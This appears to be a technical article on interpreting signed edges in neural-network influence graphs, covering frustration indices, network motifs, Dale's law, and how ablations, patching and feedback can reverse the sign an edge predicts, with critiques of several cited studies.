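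Balance stops an input's total influence on an output from changing sign. A balanced network of this kind therefore can't compute exclusive-or, however large it is, because x1 has to raise y when x2 is 0 and lower it when x2 is 1. Most useful networks probably need some imbalance.

The converse is false, because a network can respond monotonically to its inputs even if its graph is unbalanced. For example, if we change the weight from h2 to y in the exclusive-or network from −2 to −0.5, the cycle is still negative. But the slope of y now drops from 1 to 0.5 when h2 becomes active, instead of to −1, so y never falls.

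### The frustration index

Since real graphs are almost never exactly balanced, researchers measure how far they are from it. For a given choice of signs s, let

e(s) = Σ (|A_ij| − s_i · A_ij · s_j) / (2 · Σ |A_ij|),

where both sums run over all edges. An edge that is positive after the reversals adds nothing to the numerator, and a negative one adds twice its absolute weight. So e(s) is the share of the total weight that conflicts with the division into camps. The frustration index ε is the smallest value of e(s) over all possible choices of s, and it is zero exactly when the graph is balanced.

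The edges of the exclusive-or network have absolute weights that add up to 7. Four of the possible divisions are:

| nodes reversed | edge in conflict | e(s) | implied effect of x1 on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | h2 → y | 2/7 | raises it |
| h2 | s → h2 | 1/7 | raises it |
| y | h1 → y | 1/7 | lowers it |
| h1 and y | s → h1 | 1/7 | lowers it |

At least one edge of the negative cycle must be in conflict, and the cycle's lightest edge has weight 1, so ε = 1/7, or about 0.14. Three divisions give this value, but they don't all imply the same sign for the influence of x1 on y. Each implies the correct sign for some inputs, because the total influence of x1 is +1 at (0.2, 0.2) and −1 at (0.9, 0.9).

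The word "frustration" comes from the physics of magnets. In the Ising model, each atom has a spin of +1 or −1, and each pair of neighbours has a coupling. Testolin, Piccolini and Suweis (2018), in *Deep learning systems as complex networks*, use this model to introduce neural networks that settle into low-energy states. Without an external field, its energy is

E = −½ · Σ J_mn · σ_m · σ_n,

which is low when spins with a positive coupling agree and spins with a negative coupling differ. If the couplings conflict around a cycle, no arrangement satisfies them all, and the material is frustrated. Apart from scaling and a constant, e(s) is the same energy, with s in place of the spins and the weights in place of the couplings.

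Although e(s) can be as high as 1, ε never exceeds 0.5. If we reverse nodes at random, each edge is in conflict half the time, so the average of e(s) is 0.5 and its minimum, ε, cannot be higher. Even a graph with random weights has an ε a little below 0.5, because ε is the lowest e(s) among a huge number of divisions. An ε below 0.5 therefore means little unless we compare it with ε for a random graph.

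Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in reasonable time for all large graphs. Wendin and colleagues use a greedy search. It adds up the signed weights of all the edges at each node, incoming and outgoing, and reverses the node with the most negative total. It then updates the totals and repeats until none is negative. In the exclusive-or network, the totals for h2 and y are both −1 and the rest are positive. Reversing either one lowers e(s) to 1/7 and ends the search, so how the program breaks the tie determines whether x1 appears to raise or lower y. In a large graph, the search may stop before it reaches the true minimum, so it gives an upper bound on the frustration.

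### Seven image classifiers

Wendin and colleagues applied this search to seven pretrained convolutional networks, including two versions each of AlexNet and GoogLeNet. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Because the graph has a separate node for each position, each weight in a filter appears as many edges. The graphs are therefore far larger than the parameter counts suggest:

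| network | parameters (millions) | nodes (millions) | edges (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet | 1.4 | 3.9 | 0.28 |
| SqueezeNet | 1.2 | 3.3 | 0.38 |
| ResNet18 | 11.7 | 3.0 | 2.80 |
| AlexNet | 61.0 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| GoogLeNet | 7.0 | 4.8 | 1.52 |

For each network, they ran the search 80 times, starting each run with a million random reversals, and took the lowest value as the estimate. They compared it with three kinds of randomised network, known as null models:

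- Shuffled within layers: the trained weights change places inside each layer, and each filter still repeats across the image.
- Shuffled across layers: the trained weights change places throughout the network, which destroys the repetition.
- Untrained: the weights are new random numbers from the usual starting distributions.

They made 80 networks of each kind and ran the search twice on each. The trained networks had a frustration of about 0.4, and the untrained ones were close to 0.5. In all seven cases, the trained network had the lowest frustration, followed by the networks shuffled within layers and then those shuffled across layers, though the differences were small.

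The reported p-values, below 10⁻⁵⁰, make the result look more certain than it is. The 80 values for a trained network come from 80 searches of one graph, so they show that the search is reliable but not that 80 trained networks would all behave this way. The better evidence is that the order was the same in five architectures and, for two of them, in versions from different software libraries.

### How much order is 0.4?

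A frustration of 0.4 means that the best division into camps agrees with 60% of the total weight and conflicts with 40%. Random weights already allow about 50% agreement. Wendin and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are far from balanced and argue only that training produces more order than chance. The order may be limited partly because training leaves many weights with the random signs they started with, as a later section discusses.

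Part of the gap may also arise simply because a unit's incoming weights tend to share a sign. Suppose four units feed two targets, with weights of +1 to one target and −1 to the other. This layer is balanced, because reversing the second target makes every edge positive. If the eight weights are shuffled so that the targets receive (+, +, −, −) and (+, −, +, −), even the best division leaves two of the eight edges in conflict, and the frustration is 0.25. Shuffling within layers, the closest of the three null models, breaks up any such tendency, so trained networks could be less frustrated than this null model for that reason alone.

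Some trained units have weights that are nearly all of one sign. *Denoising autoencoder with modulated lateral connections learns invariant representations of natural images* (2014) examined a ReLU network trained to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones. The units whose activity changed least when an image varied in some respect tended to have all negative weights. A unit that computes ReLU(1 − a − b) shows how this can work. For inputs of 0 or 1, it returns 1 if neither a nor b is active and 0 otherwise, so it does not distinguish between a and b. After a sign flip, it detects "a or b". Sign flips remove this kind of inhibition entirely, so an index of frustration should count it as order. But this order lies within single units and is little evidence of how distant parts of a network fit together.

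The study did not compare the trained networks with a null model that shuffles weights only among the inputs to the same unit, which would preserve each unit's balance of positive and negative input weights. If the trained networks were still less frustrated than this null model, the difference would reflect a more interesting kind of organisation than that balance.

Wendin and colleagues find it unclear why the networks shuffled within layers are less frustrated than the untrained ones, since both are convolutional. An imbalance between positive and negative weight in whole layers might also explain this result. Shuffling within a layer preserves the layer's total positive and negative weight. If 55% of that weight is negative, reversing all the units on one side of the layer leaves only 45% in conflict, however the individual weights are arranged. Shuffling across layers would dilute this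 imbalance, and untrained weights would not have one, because their distributions are symmetric around zero.

The index also depends on how the weights are scaled, even when the scaling doesn't change the network's output. In the exclusive-or network, we can multiply everything that enters h2, including its bias, by 4 and divide the weight from h2 to y by 4. The new unit is ReLU(4s − 4), its outgoing weight is −0.5, and y is the same for every input. But the total weight is now 8.5, the lightest edge of the cycle has weight 0.5, and the frustration drops from 0.14 to 0.06. Any ReLU network can be rescaled this way. Rescaling can't turn an unbalanced graph into a balanced one, but because it changes the frustration, a difference in frustration between two architectures may mean nothing. Comparing a network with shuffled copies of itself is safer.

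### The graph for a single image

Wendin and colleagues also computed the frustration of the subnetwork that each of about 500 images activates. They removed all inactive units, every edge that max-pooling did not use, and all outputs except the predicted class. These subnetworks were nearly always less frustrated than the whole network.

This is what we would expect if conflicting routes served different images. In the exclusive-or network, h2 is inactive at (0.2, 0.2), and removing it leaves no cycle and no frustration. But removing nodes also breaks cycles in a random graph. Selecting active units can also lower frustration, because a ReLU unit is active only if its summed input is positive. Since the units that feed it never have negative outputs, the selection tends to keep units whose edges from other active units are mostly positive, and a graph with mostly positive edges has low frustration.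 Both effects would also occur in an untrained network. Computing the same subnetworks for the null models would show how much of the reduction in frustration is due to training.

### Near-monotone responses

Lower frustration should make a network's outputs easier to predict from its signs. To test this, Wendin and colleagues used the camps found by the search. In each input image, they raised the pixel values in one camp and lowered those in the other by random amounts. They also used the camps to predict which of the network's 1,000 class scores would rise and which would fall, and for each trial they measured the fraction Ω of scores that moved as predicted.

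Because opposing routes exist, the search does not determine whether the scores will move as predicted or in the opposite direction, as the three tied divisions of the exclusive-or network illustrate. The test therefore counts either outcome as order. A network has a monotonicity score of λ if Ω differs from 0.5 by at least λ in a fraction 2λ of the trials. For example, a score of 0.2 means that in 40% of trials, either at least 70% of the class scores moved as predicted or at least 70% moved the opposite way. A perfectly monotone network has a score of 0.5.

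With 1,000 images and 100 changes to each, the trained networks scored between 0.1 and 0.25. The controls almost never exceeded 0.05. One control used untrained networks instead of shuffled ones, because the shuffled networks' activations sometimes vanished or exploded. The other used the trained networks with random camps.

The paper's description suggests that the random camps replace both the predictions for the outputs and the changes to the pixels. If so, they are a weak control, because a thousand random predictions match about half of any set of movements. The score would then be about 0.03 for every network, even one whose class scores all rose together. A stricter control would keep the predictions for the outputs and randomise only the pixels.

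The trained networks may respond more strongly to these camps than to random ones simply because the camps change the image more broadly. In a convolutional network, many pixels of the same color channel have the same total weight, and Wendin and colleagues note that nodes with identical totals flip together. If whole color channels end up in one camp, the change is partly a shift in color or brightness across the image. Random camps produce fine noise, which filters tend to average out. Brightening every pixel, or choosing a camp at random for each channel, would test this explanation.

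For a given image, nearly all the changes pushed the scores to the same side of 0.5, whatever their size. This is not very surprising, because all the changes to an image move a given pixel in the same direction and differ only in the amount. If the amounts are uniform between zero and some maximum, the cosine similarity between two changes averages about 0.75. It is more informative that the side often differed between images, except in SqueezeNet and the two AlexNets. In the other four networks, the signs give the direction of a typical response only up to a reversal that depends on the image.

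Wendin and colleagues suggest that near-monotonicity is a form of implicit regularisation, a simplicity that training produces without being designed to, and that it might help networks generalise to new data. They call for further analysis before drawing conclusions. Their networks all classify ImageNet photographs and had finished training, so the study cannot show when near-monotonicity appears or whether less frustrated networks generalise better. Tracking frustration during training, with and without randomised labels, would be a direct way to test both.

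### Small patterns and feedback loops

Frustration is a single number for a whole graph, so it does not show where the conflicts are. An older approach counts small patterns of connections, called motifs, to find those that occur more often than in random graphs. Testolin and colleagues had argued for studying trained networks with such tools, and Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019), in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, searched for motifs in a small classifier with layers of 31, 20, 10 and 4 units. They trained it from three kinds of random initial weights on two artificial datasets, one with a tree-like hierarchy of categories and one with four independent clusters.

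Every unit in such a network connects to every unit in the next layer, so the graph has no distinctive shape until someone removes the weak edges. Zambra and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the weights and removed those near its center. If the weights followed the curve exactly, their threshold would remove about 73% of them. They sorted the remaining edges into strongly positive, strongly negative and mild ones. For each motif they then computed

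Z = (count in the network − average count in random graphs) / standard deviation in random graphs.

Two four-node patterns stood out for every kind of starting weights. One was the diamond, in which a unit reaches another through each of two intermediate units. Biologists find the same patterns in the networks of proteins that carry signals inside cells. Zambra and colleagues suggest that both kinds of network may use them to combine simple yes-or-no decisions into complex ones.

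The diamond is also the smallest pattern that can be frustrated in a layered network with one route per intermediate unit, and the exclusive-or network contains a diamond whose two routes have opposite signs. But the four-node results measure how often the diamond occurs, not how often its routes agree in sign. They also don't show that training creates the diamond, because the same two patterns were already the most prominent before training for two of the three kinds of starting weights. Zambra and colleagues warn that the layered design might favour these patterns. If the random graphs do not preserve the layers, any layered network would appear to have too many diamonds. Six-node patterns varied more between datasets and starting weights, but they were hard to interpret, and some of the variation might come from randomness in training.

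In a recurrent network, the signs of the directed loops limit how the network can behave. By Thomas's rules, a network needs a positive loop to have several stationary states and a negative loop to sustain oscillation. *Effects of Hebbian learning on the dynamics and structure of random networks* (Siri, Quoy and colleagues, 2007) measured how the balance between positive and negative loops changed as a network learned. The networks had 500 neurons, each connected to 15% of the others. On average, a quarter of the neurons were inhibitory, with only negative outgoing weights, and the rest were excitatory, with only positive ones. At each learning step, all the weights decayed slightly, and connections from active neurons changed according to the activity at both ends, but no weight could change sign.

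Siri and colleagues multiplied the direct influences around each loop of two or three neurons and computed the positive loops' share of the total. The values were very noisy for the first 20 or so learning steps. The share for two-neuron loops then settled at about 0.47, rose to 0.5 by step 50, and climbed after step 100 to about 0.62. For three-neuron loops, it rose from about 0.5 to 0.56. Meanwhile, the network's activity changed from chaos to a regular oscillation and finally to a fixed point, as one would expect if the positive loops' share were growing.

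The final shares have a simple explanation, however. A loop is positive if it passes through an even number of inhibitory neurons. If a quarter of the neurons are inhibitory and all connections are about equally strong, the positive share is

- 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 for loops of two neurons, and
- 0.75³ + 3 · 0.75 · 0.25² = 0.5625 for loops of three.

These are almost exactly the reported values. At the start, the inhibitory connections were three times as strong as the excitatory ones, to make up for their smaller number. With these initial strengths, the same calculation gives a share of 0.5 for both lengths. The decay gradually erased them, while the learning rule applied the same formula to both kinds of neuron. The share of positive loops may therefore have risen only because inhibition lost its extra strength, without any selection of particular loops.

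To study how tightly neurons cluster, Siri and colleagues compared their networks with copies in which they had swapped weights of the same sign. Applying the same control to the loops would show whether learning arranged them in any more specific way.

The early change is harder to explain from the weights. When Siri and colleagues repeated the calculation with weights instead of influences, the late rise was the same but the initial shortfall of positive loops disappeared. The signs are identical in both calculations, so the shortfall came from the neurons' slopes, which depend on their activity.

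### Objects and backgrounds

None of these measures depends on what the units represent. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce (2026), in *Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models*, asked whether positive and negative weights carry different kinds of information. They started from Dale's law, the neuroscience principle that a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits them all. An artificial neuron can excite some targets and inhibit others. A Dale index measures how nearly a unit's outgoing weights share one sign. Among networks trained on ImageNet, those with a higher index in the output layer were more accurate. This correlation doesn't show that sharing a sign improves accuracy, since more accurate networks also differ in other ways.

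Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce studied the effects of the signs by combining ablation with feature visualisation, which uses optimisation to create an image that strongly activates a unit. Removing a unit's positive inputs disrupted the object in the image and its coarse structure, while removing the negative inputs mainly changed the background texture. In intermediate layers, the channels with the most consistently positive outputs responded to compact, object-like features, and those with the most consistently negative outputs responded to features spread across the background.

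The separation was stronger in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause errors, and it also appeared in networks trained without labels. It disappeared when the activation function could return negative values, likely because a unit with a negative activation makes a contribution opposite in sign to its weight.

A network can be frustrated even when every unit follows Dale's law. Every unit in the exclusive-or network follows it, since only h2 has a negative outgoing weight, and that is its only outgoing weight. A single layer in which each source has outputs of one sign is balanced, because we can reverse the inhibitory sources. But reversing them also flips the signs of the edges from the previous layer, which may create new conflicts there. The sharing of signs that Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce measured at the output could lower a network's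 overall frustration, as in the example with four sources and two targets, without making its earlier layers more consistent.

Earlier layers seem to use signs differently from later ones. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) computed how each position in each channel of ResNet-50 contributed to the target output, then added up the positive and negative contributions separately. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also had large negative ones. This relationship weakened steadily through the network. The paper proposes that edges and textures at neighbouring positions are strongly correlated, so an early channel needs contributions of both signs to remove the redundancy, much as cells in the retina respond to the difference between a spot and its surroundings. If so, positive and negative contributions would come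 from separate channels mainly in later layers.

Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce looked for the same division in the visual cortex of monkeys. They generated images that neurons in three visual areas preferred, then fitted linear models that predicted each neuron's response from the units just before a classifier's output. Removing the positive inputs from these models changed the preferred features more than removing the negative ones did. Units with mostly positive outputs again had compact features, and units with mostly negative outputs had larger, more dispersed ones. The signs belong to the fitted models, so they do not identify excitatory or inhibitory synapses in the brain. But the models suggest that background features reduce a neuron's response, and clearing the background around a neuron's preferred feature did strengthen the real neuron's response.

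## Does a signed edge predict the result of an intervention?

Researchers usually check an edge by changing its source by a large amount, letting everything after it respond, and observing the target. The target may then move opposite to the predicted direction, or not move at all.

### Nudges, ablations and swaps

Researchers use small nudges, ablations and activation patching, which replaces a unit's value with its value from another input. In the exclusive-or network, these changes can have opposite effects. At x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.3, s is 1.2, y is 0.8 and the slope of y with respect to x1 is −1.

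| change to x1 | new x1 | new y | actual effect | effect estimated from the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nudge | 0.91 | 0.79 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| ablation | 0 | 0.3 | −0.5 | +0.9 |
| swap from an input where x1 = 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| swap from an input where x1 = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | +0.8 |

Lowering x1 raises y until s reaches 1. Below that point h2 is inactive, so lowering x1 any further lowers y. The ablation and the last swap go well past this point, and the slope predicts the wrong sign for both.

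Here, "x1 inhibits y" is true as a claim about nudges but false as a claim about ablation. The nudge shows that slightly more x1 would lower y at this input, while the ablation shows that y is higher than it would be if x1 were zero. Each swap shows how the difference in x1 between this input and another would by itself change y, so the sign of the effect depends on the other input.

The reference value also matters. If the average of x1 were 0.5, replacing x1 with its average would leave y at 0.8, and x1 would seem to have no effect. *Temporal Functional Circuits* (2026) tests forecasting networks that have a learned curve on each edge, setting an edge's output to zero in one test and to its average in another, because a zero can put the rest of the network into a state that never occurs on real data. It measures the change in prediction error, which rises if the edge was useful. This change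 does not show the edge's sign, since an inhibitory edge can be as useful as an activating one.

### Saturation

An output can depend on a unit even when its slope with respect to that unit is zero. Consider y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), which returns 1 if either a or b is 1. When both are 1, the ReLU has zero slope, so neither a nor b has an edge to y. Ablating either one leaves y at 1, but ablating both lowers y to 0. Someone who ablated the units only one at a time would find no effect, as the graph predicts, and would miss that y depends entirely on the pair. Integrated gradients, with (0, 0) as the reference, would give each unit a contribution of +0.5.

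Attention weights saturate in a similar way. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared the effects of real swaps in language models with estimates from attribution patching, which predicts the effect of a swap from a slope. Estimates are useful because large models have far too many activations to swap one at a time. The 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching missed some units with large effects, many of them attention queries and keys.

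If only one token's score in an attention layer changes, that token's attention weight follows a sigmoid. Suppose the score starts 8 above the point where the weight is one half, which makes the weight 0.9997, and a swap lowers the score by 10. The weight falls to 0.12. Multiplying the starting slope, 0.0003, by the change of 10 gives an estimated fall of 0.003, which is more than 250 times too small. The sign is still right, because the layer's output moves in only one direction as a single score changes.

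Kramár and colleagues corrected for this by recomputing the attention weights with the swapped query or key and using slopes only for the rest of the network. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less computation than running the model twice. In a test on Pythia-12B, the correction recovered many of the missed units.

### Cancelling paths

The other problem that Kramár and colleagues found is more serious for signs. A unit may affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may nearly cancel. Attribution patching can then get the sign of the total effect wrong even if it estimates each effect fairly well. Suppose the direct effect of a swap is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of +1. If the slopes overestimate the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is +0.1, ten times too small. If they overestimate it by 15%, the estimated total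 is −0.35, which has the wrong sign.

This seems to happen in real models. For two of the worst misses, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effects. The median ratio was 0.77 among units that had a direct effect.

To find such units, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, compute a new estimate each time, and average the absolute values. Blocking a layer that carries one of the cancelling effects reveals the other. Taking absolute values discards the sign, which they don't need because they measure importance by magnitude. An analyst who wants signs could keep the separate estimates instead. If blocking one layer reverses the sign of a unit's estimate, the sign depends on a balance between paths and needs a direct test.

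Kramár and colleagues use their estimates only as a first filter, then perform real swaps on the units with the highest scores. The same two steps would work for signed edges, because a real swap gives the correct sign for that pair of inputs.

### Layers that compensate

When researchers began ablating parts of language models, the effects were often smaller than they expected. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. They also found that late feedforward layers lower the score of the most likely next token. These effects surprised them because the models were trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might have taught the models to cope with missing parts.

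*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes one mechanism, called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds x to a word's score and a later component adds −0.7x in response, for a net effect of 0.3x. Ablating the head removes both terms, so the score falls by 0.3x instead of x. The later component's contribution rises from −0.7x to 0, which can look like a repair, although the component has only stopped cancelling part of the head's output. Ablating the head may also make the residual stream smaller, in which case the final normalisation layer divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow.

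In a signed influence graph, anti-erasure is just two paths with opposite signs. The head has a direct edge of +1 to the score and a path of −0.7 through the later component. The direct edge gives the right prediction when an experiment holds the later component fixed, but an ablation that lets that component change measures the total influence of +0.3. If the later component overcorrected, the ablation would move the score in the direction opposite to the edge's prediction.

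More recent work suggests that this kind of opposition is common even without an intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers tended to write in opposing directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. For two contributions of equal length, that means the second cancels a fifth of the first. Layers further apart mostly did not oppose each other. The opposition was absent early in training and grew stronger later.

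Patrawala and colleagues tested for a causal connection by scaling one layer's contribution to between zero and twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition grew nearly linearly with the size of the contribution. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes restored part of it, mostly in early layers. They caution that such extreme changes put the model in states it does not normally reach, and that this compensation may have a different cause.

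They then used the Jacobian to find out which directions the next layer opposes. Let J be the Jacobian of a layer's contribution with respect to its input. A small push of unit length in direction v becomes v + Jv in the stream, so its remaining size along v is

1 + vᵀJv.

Patrawala and colleagues average J with its transpose. This leaves vᵀJv unchanged for every v and yields a set of perpendicular directions, each with a number λ equal to vᵀJv. A push along a direction with λ = −1 disappears, and one with λ = 0.5 grows by half. They looked at the 50 directions that accounted for the largest share of the previous layer's contribution. Where the layers opposed each other, λ clustered near −1 and 0.5, so the next layer removed some directions and strengthened others instead of shrinking the whole contribution evenly. Elsewhere, λ clustered near zero. The 50 directions cover only a little over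 15% of the contribution's variance, so the rest may behave differently.

A direct edge can therefore overstate the effect of an intervention. If a feature writes in a direction with λ = −1, it has a strong direct edge through the residual stream to features several layers later, but the next layer cancels that influence along a second path. Ablating the feature would then barely change the later ones. With a cross-layer transcoder, a single feature can sometimes include both the original write and the next layer's correction, so its edge already accounts for the cancellation.

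Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2, although Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that GPT-2's feedforward layers resist small pushes. The results are compatible because one experiment used random pushes and the other measured what the previous layer wrote.

### Feedback

In a recurrent network, a unit can affect itself through other units, and the direct and total influences may have opposite signs even for the smallest nudge. Suppose an excitatory unit E and an inhibitory unit I have settled at a steady state. For small departures from that state, let

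- E = 2E − 2I + h_E
- I = 2E − I + h_I

where h_E and h_I are changes in the input from outside. E excites both units, and I inhibits both. If E stays fixed, raising h_I by 1 raises I by 0.5. If both can respond, the new steady state has E lower by 1 and I lower by 0.5. The extra input at first excites I, which inhibits E. E then sends less excitation to I, and this loss is larger than the extra input.

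Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical response. In a network with one excitatory unit (E) and one inhibitory unit (I), it occurs when E excites itself so strongly that its activity would be unstable if I's activity were held constant. In this example, E's weight to itself is 2, which is above the threshold of 1. In a larger network with a stable steady state, a unit responds paradoxically exactly when holding it fixed would leave the rest of the network with an odd number of unstable patterns of activity.

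The network has infinitely many paths because a path can go around the loops any number of times. In this example, the products along longer paths keep growing, so their sum does not converge and we have to solve the equations instead. An experimenter who stimulated I and saw its activity settle at a lower level might wrongly conclude that the stimulation inhibits I.

A similar puzzle arose in the visual cortex of mice. Excitatory neurons that respond to similar images have strong excitatory connections to one another, but Chettih and Harvey (2019) found that stimulating one neuron mostly suppressed others with similar preferences. Sadeh and Clopath (2020), in *Theory of Neuronal Perturbome*, explained this by adding up paths in model networks. The direct connection between two excitatory neurons is positive, a path through one inhibitory neuron is negative, and a path through two is positive.

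Sadeh and Clopath showed that strengthening all the inhibitory connections reduces the net influence but leaves it positive. Reversing the sign also requires strong connections from excitatory neurons to inhibitory neurons with similar preferences. Even then, pairs with nearly identical preferences could excite each other. The sign of the net influence therefore depended on how the connection strengths were distributed, even though the sign of every connection was known.

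### A graph made from ablations

Researchers can ablate each unit and record what changes, instead of using derivatives. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) does this for Geneformer and scGPT, two transformers trained on gene activity in single cells. The nodes are sparse autoencoder features, which Kendiukhov labelled using databases of gene function.

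In the main experiment, Kendiukhov set 120 Geneformer features to zero, one at a time, in 200 cells from the human leukaemia cell line K562. A feature in a later layer received an edge if its average change was more than half a standard deviation and its changes had the same sign in over 70% of cells. This produced 52,116 edges, of which Kendiukhov calls 80.1% inhibitory.

Under the derivative convention, those edges are activating. Kendiukhov subtracts the target's normal value from its value after the ablation, so a negative number means that the target fell when the source was missing. The source must have been raising it. The four experiments translate as follows:

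| model and cells | edges | activating | inhibitory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer, K562 cells | 52,116 | 80.1% | 19.9% |
| Geneformer, K562 cells, features learned from several tissues | 8,298 | 79.9% | 20.1% |
| Geneformer, cells from several tissues | 5,098 | 89.4% | 10.6% |
| scGPT, cells from several tissues | 31,380 | 65.5% | 34.5% |

Kendiukhov's interpretation fits the translated signs. For example, the paper describes a DNA repair feature as driving a DNA damage feature, although the edge between them is "inhibitory". The "inhibitory dominance" in the paper's title therefore means that activation dominates, and readers need to reverse these percentages before comparing them with those from other methods.

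The edges also record total influence, because everything after the ablated feature can respond. Kendiukhov describes a chain from a DNA damage feature in layer 0, through a feature in layer 5, to a cell-division feature in layer 17. Kendiukhov reads another edge, directly from the first feature to the last, as a connection that bypasses layer 5. But ablating the first feature also changes the second, so this edge includes the effect of the chain. Repeating the ablation with the layer 5 feature held at its normal value would show whether a bypass exists.

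Some of the inhibitory edges may come from the autoencoders rather than from Geneformer or scGPT. Each autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest features at a position and sets the rest to zero. If an ablation weakens one of these features enough, another takes its place, even if nothing in the model was suppressing it. The size of the graph is also uncertain. The paper's counts for the four source layers in the main experiment add up to 164,872 edges, but the total it gives is 52,116, and its description of how it combined the counts does not explain the difference.

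Kendiukhov also compared the edges with experiments on real K562 cells, in which biologists had reduced the activity of one gene at a time. For each edge, Kendiukhov paired the genes most associated with the source feature with those most associated with the target feature. Kendiukhov used the sign of the edge to predict whether reducing the activity of the first gene in a pair would raise or lower the activity of the second. These predictions were right for 56.4% of the 282,250 gene pairs. The predicted and measured sizes of the effects were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.038.

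Kendiukhov compares the 56.4% with a chance level of 50%, but the right baseline could be higher because most of the edges have the same sign. Suppose 80% of the predictions and 60% of the measured changes were decreases. Even if the predictions were unrelated to the changes, they would be right 0.8 · 0.6 + 0.2 · 0.4 = 56% of the time. Shuffling the predictions among the gene pairs would give a fairer baseline. Another of Kendiukhov's tests was also close to chance: the predicted targets were significantly more likely than other genes to respond for 36 of 599 reduced genes, or 6%, and the significance threshold alone would produce about 5%.

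This comparison tests whether the graph describes gene regulation in cells. It provides little evidence about whether the edges correctly describe Geneformer, because a model can rely on patterns that have no causal role in a cell. If two genes are usually active together, a model can use one to predict the other even if neither affects the other. Kendiukhov concludes that the models learned mostly this kind of association. *Temporal Functional Circuits* makes the same distinction for forecasting networks, where ablating an edge reveals how the model computes its forecast but not what causes the events it forecasts.

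### Testing attribution graphs

Attribution graphs need their own tests because their edges are exact only for a frozen copy of the model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore change feature activations in the original model and compare the effects on other features and the output with those expected from the graph. They report that the results generally agree qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations.

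This agreement about direction is encouraging, because direction is the main thing a signed graph has to predict. Some deviation is expected, because attention weights and normalisation factors can change in the original model but not in the copy. Error nodes probably also contribute, because the part of the computation they represent can change when an earlier feature changes.

It is harder to show that interventions chosen from a graph work better than those chosen by a simpler method. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov tested this in *DifFRACT* (2026) on FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion model that generates images from text in four steps. The model tends to give objects their usual colors, so a request for a white stop sign often produces a red one. Mazur and colleagues found a feature for red regions in the image and traced its incoming edges. Features associated with the words "stop sign" activated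 it, and features for the requested color inhibited it, but usually less strongly.

They then suppressed the red feature together with three others, using different methods to choose the three. One method took features with activating edges in the red feature's attribution graph. Another took those that were most often active at the same time as the red feature across 48 prompts, which requires no graph. Each method produced 240 images, and a person labelled them without knowing which method had produced which image:

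| features suppressed | requested color | object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| plus three that distinguish the prompt from a neutral one | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| plus three often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| plus three from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's features produced the requested color slightly more often than the co-active features, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also destroyed the object less often. Nearly all of their failures came from one prompt, for a blue strawberry, where they destroyed the object in all 30 images. The other 210 images had about three failures. Mazur and colleagues suggest that a strawberry is hard to recognise without its red associations.

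The advantage was larger in two other image generators, where a vision-language model did the labelling. For prompts whose images had originally shown the usual color, suppressing the graph's features produced the requested color in 81.9% of images from FLUX.1[dev], compared with 62.7% for suppressing co-active features. For SD3.5-medium, the rates were 65.7% and 41.4%. The graphs therefore seem to help, but co-activation is a strong baseline. A good result after suppressing several features doesn't show that every edge has the right sign or size.

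Mazur and colleagues tested a negative edge as well. A feature that is active on the word "dog" had many inhibitory edges to features for cats, so they expected it to keep cats out of pictures of dogs. They tried to turn dogs into cats in 36 images:

- Reversing the suppressor alone never produced a cat.
- Reversing the dog features alone, at strength −60, usually removed the dog but produced a cat only once.
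- Reversing the dog features at −20 and the suppressor at −30 produced a cat in 36.1% of images.

This supports the negative edges, though the strength of the dog intervention changed along with the suppressor, as Mazur and colleagues acknowledge. Testing the dog features alone at −20 would separate the two effects. Multiplying the suppressor's activation by −30 also turns its inhibitory contribution into an activating one 30 times as large, so the cats may have appeared because the altered feature promoted them, not just because inhibition was removed. Setting the suppressor to zero would better test whether it normally inhibits cat features.

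The graphs also correctly predicted when suppressing text features would have the most effect. Contributions from the text made up 89.9% of the total at the first denoising step but only 5.4% at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it. Earlier work had shown that diffusion models rely on the prompt mainly at the start, but the graphs recovered this pattern from internal connections.

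A graph can still omit much of what drives its target. For targets in the image stream, named features accounted for 46% of the total input and error nodes for 30%. For targets in the text stream, features accounted for 84%, so researchers may be able to trace causes further there.

### How far a causal reading goes

The case for reading edges as causes is stronger for neural networks than for most systems. Researchers can compute every influence, repeat an experiment on the same input, and hold any unit fixed, so they don't have to infer causes from correlations. A derivative describes the effect of a real, though very small, intervention.

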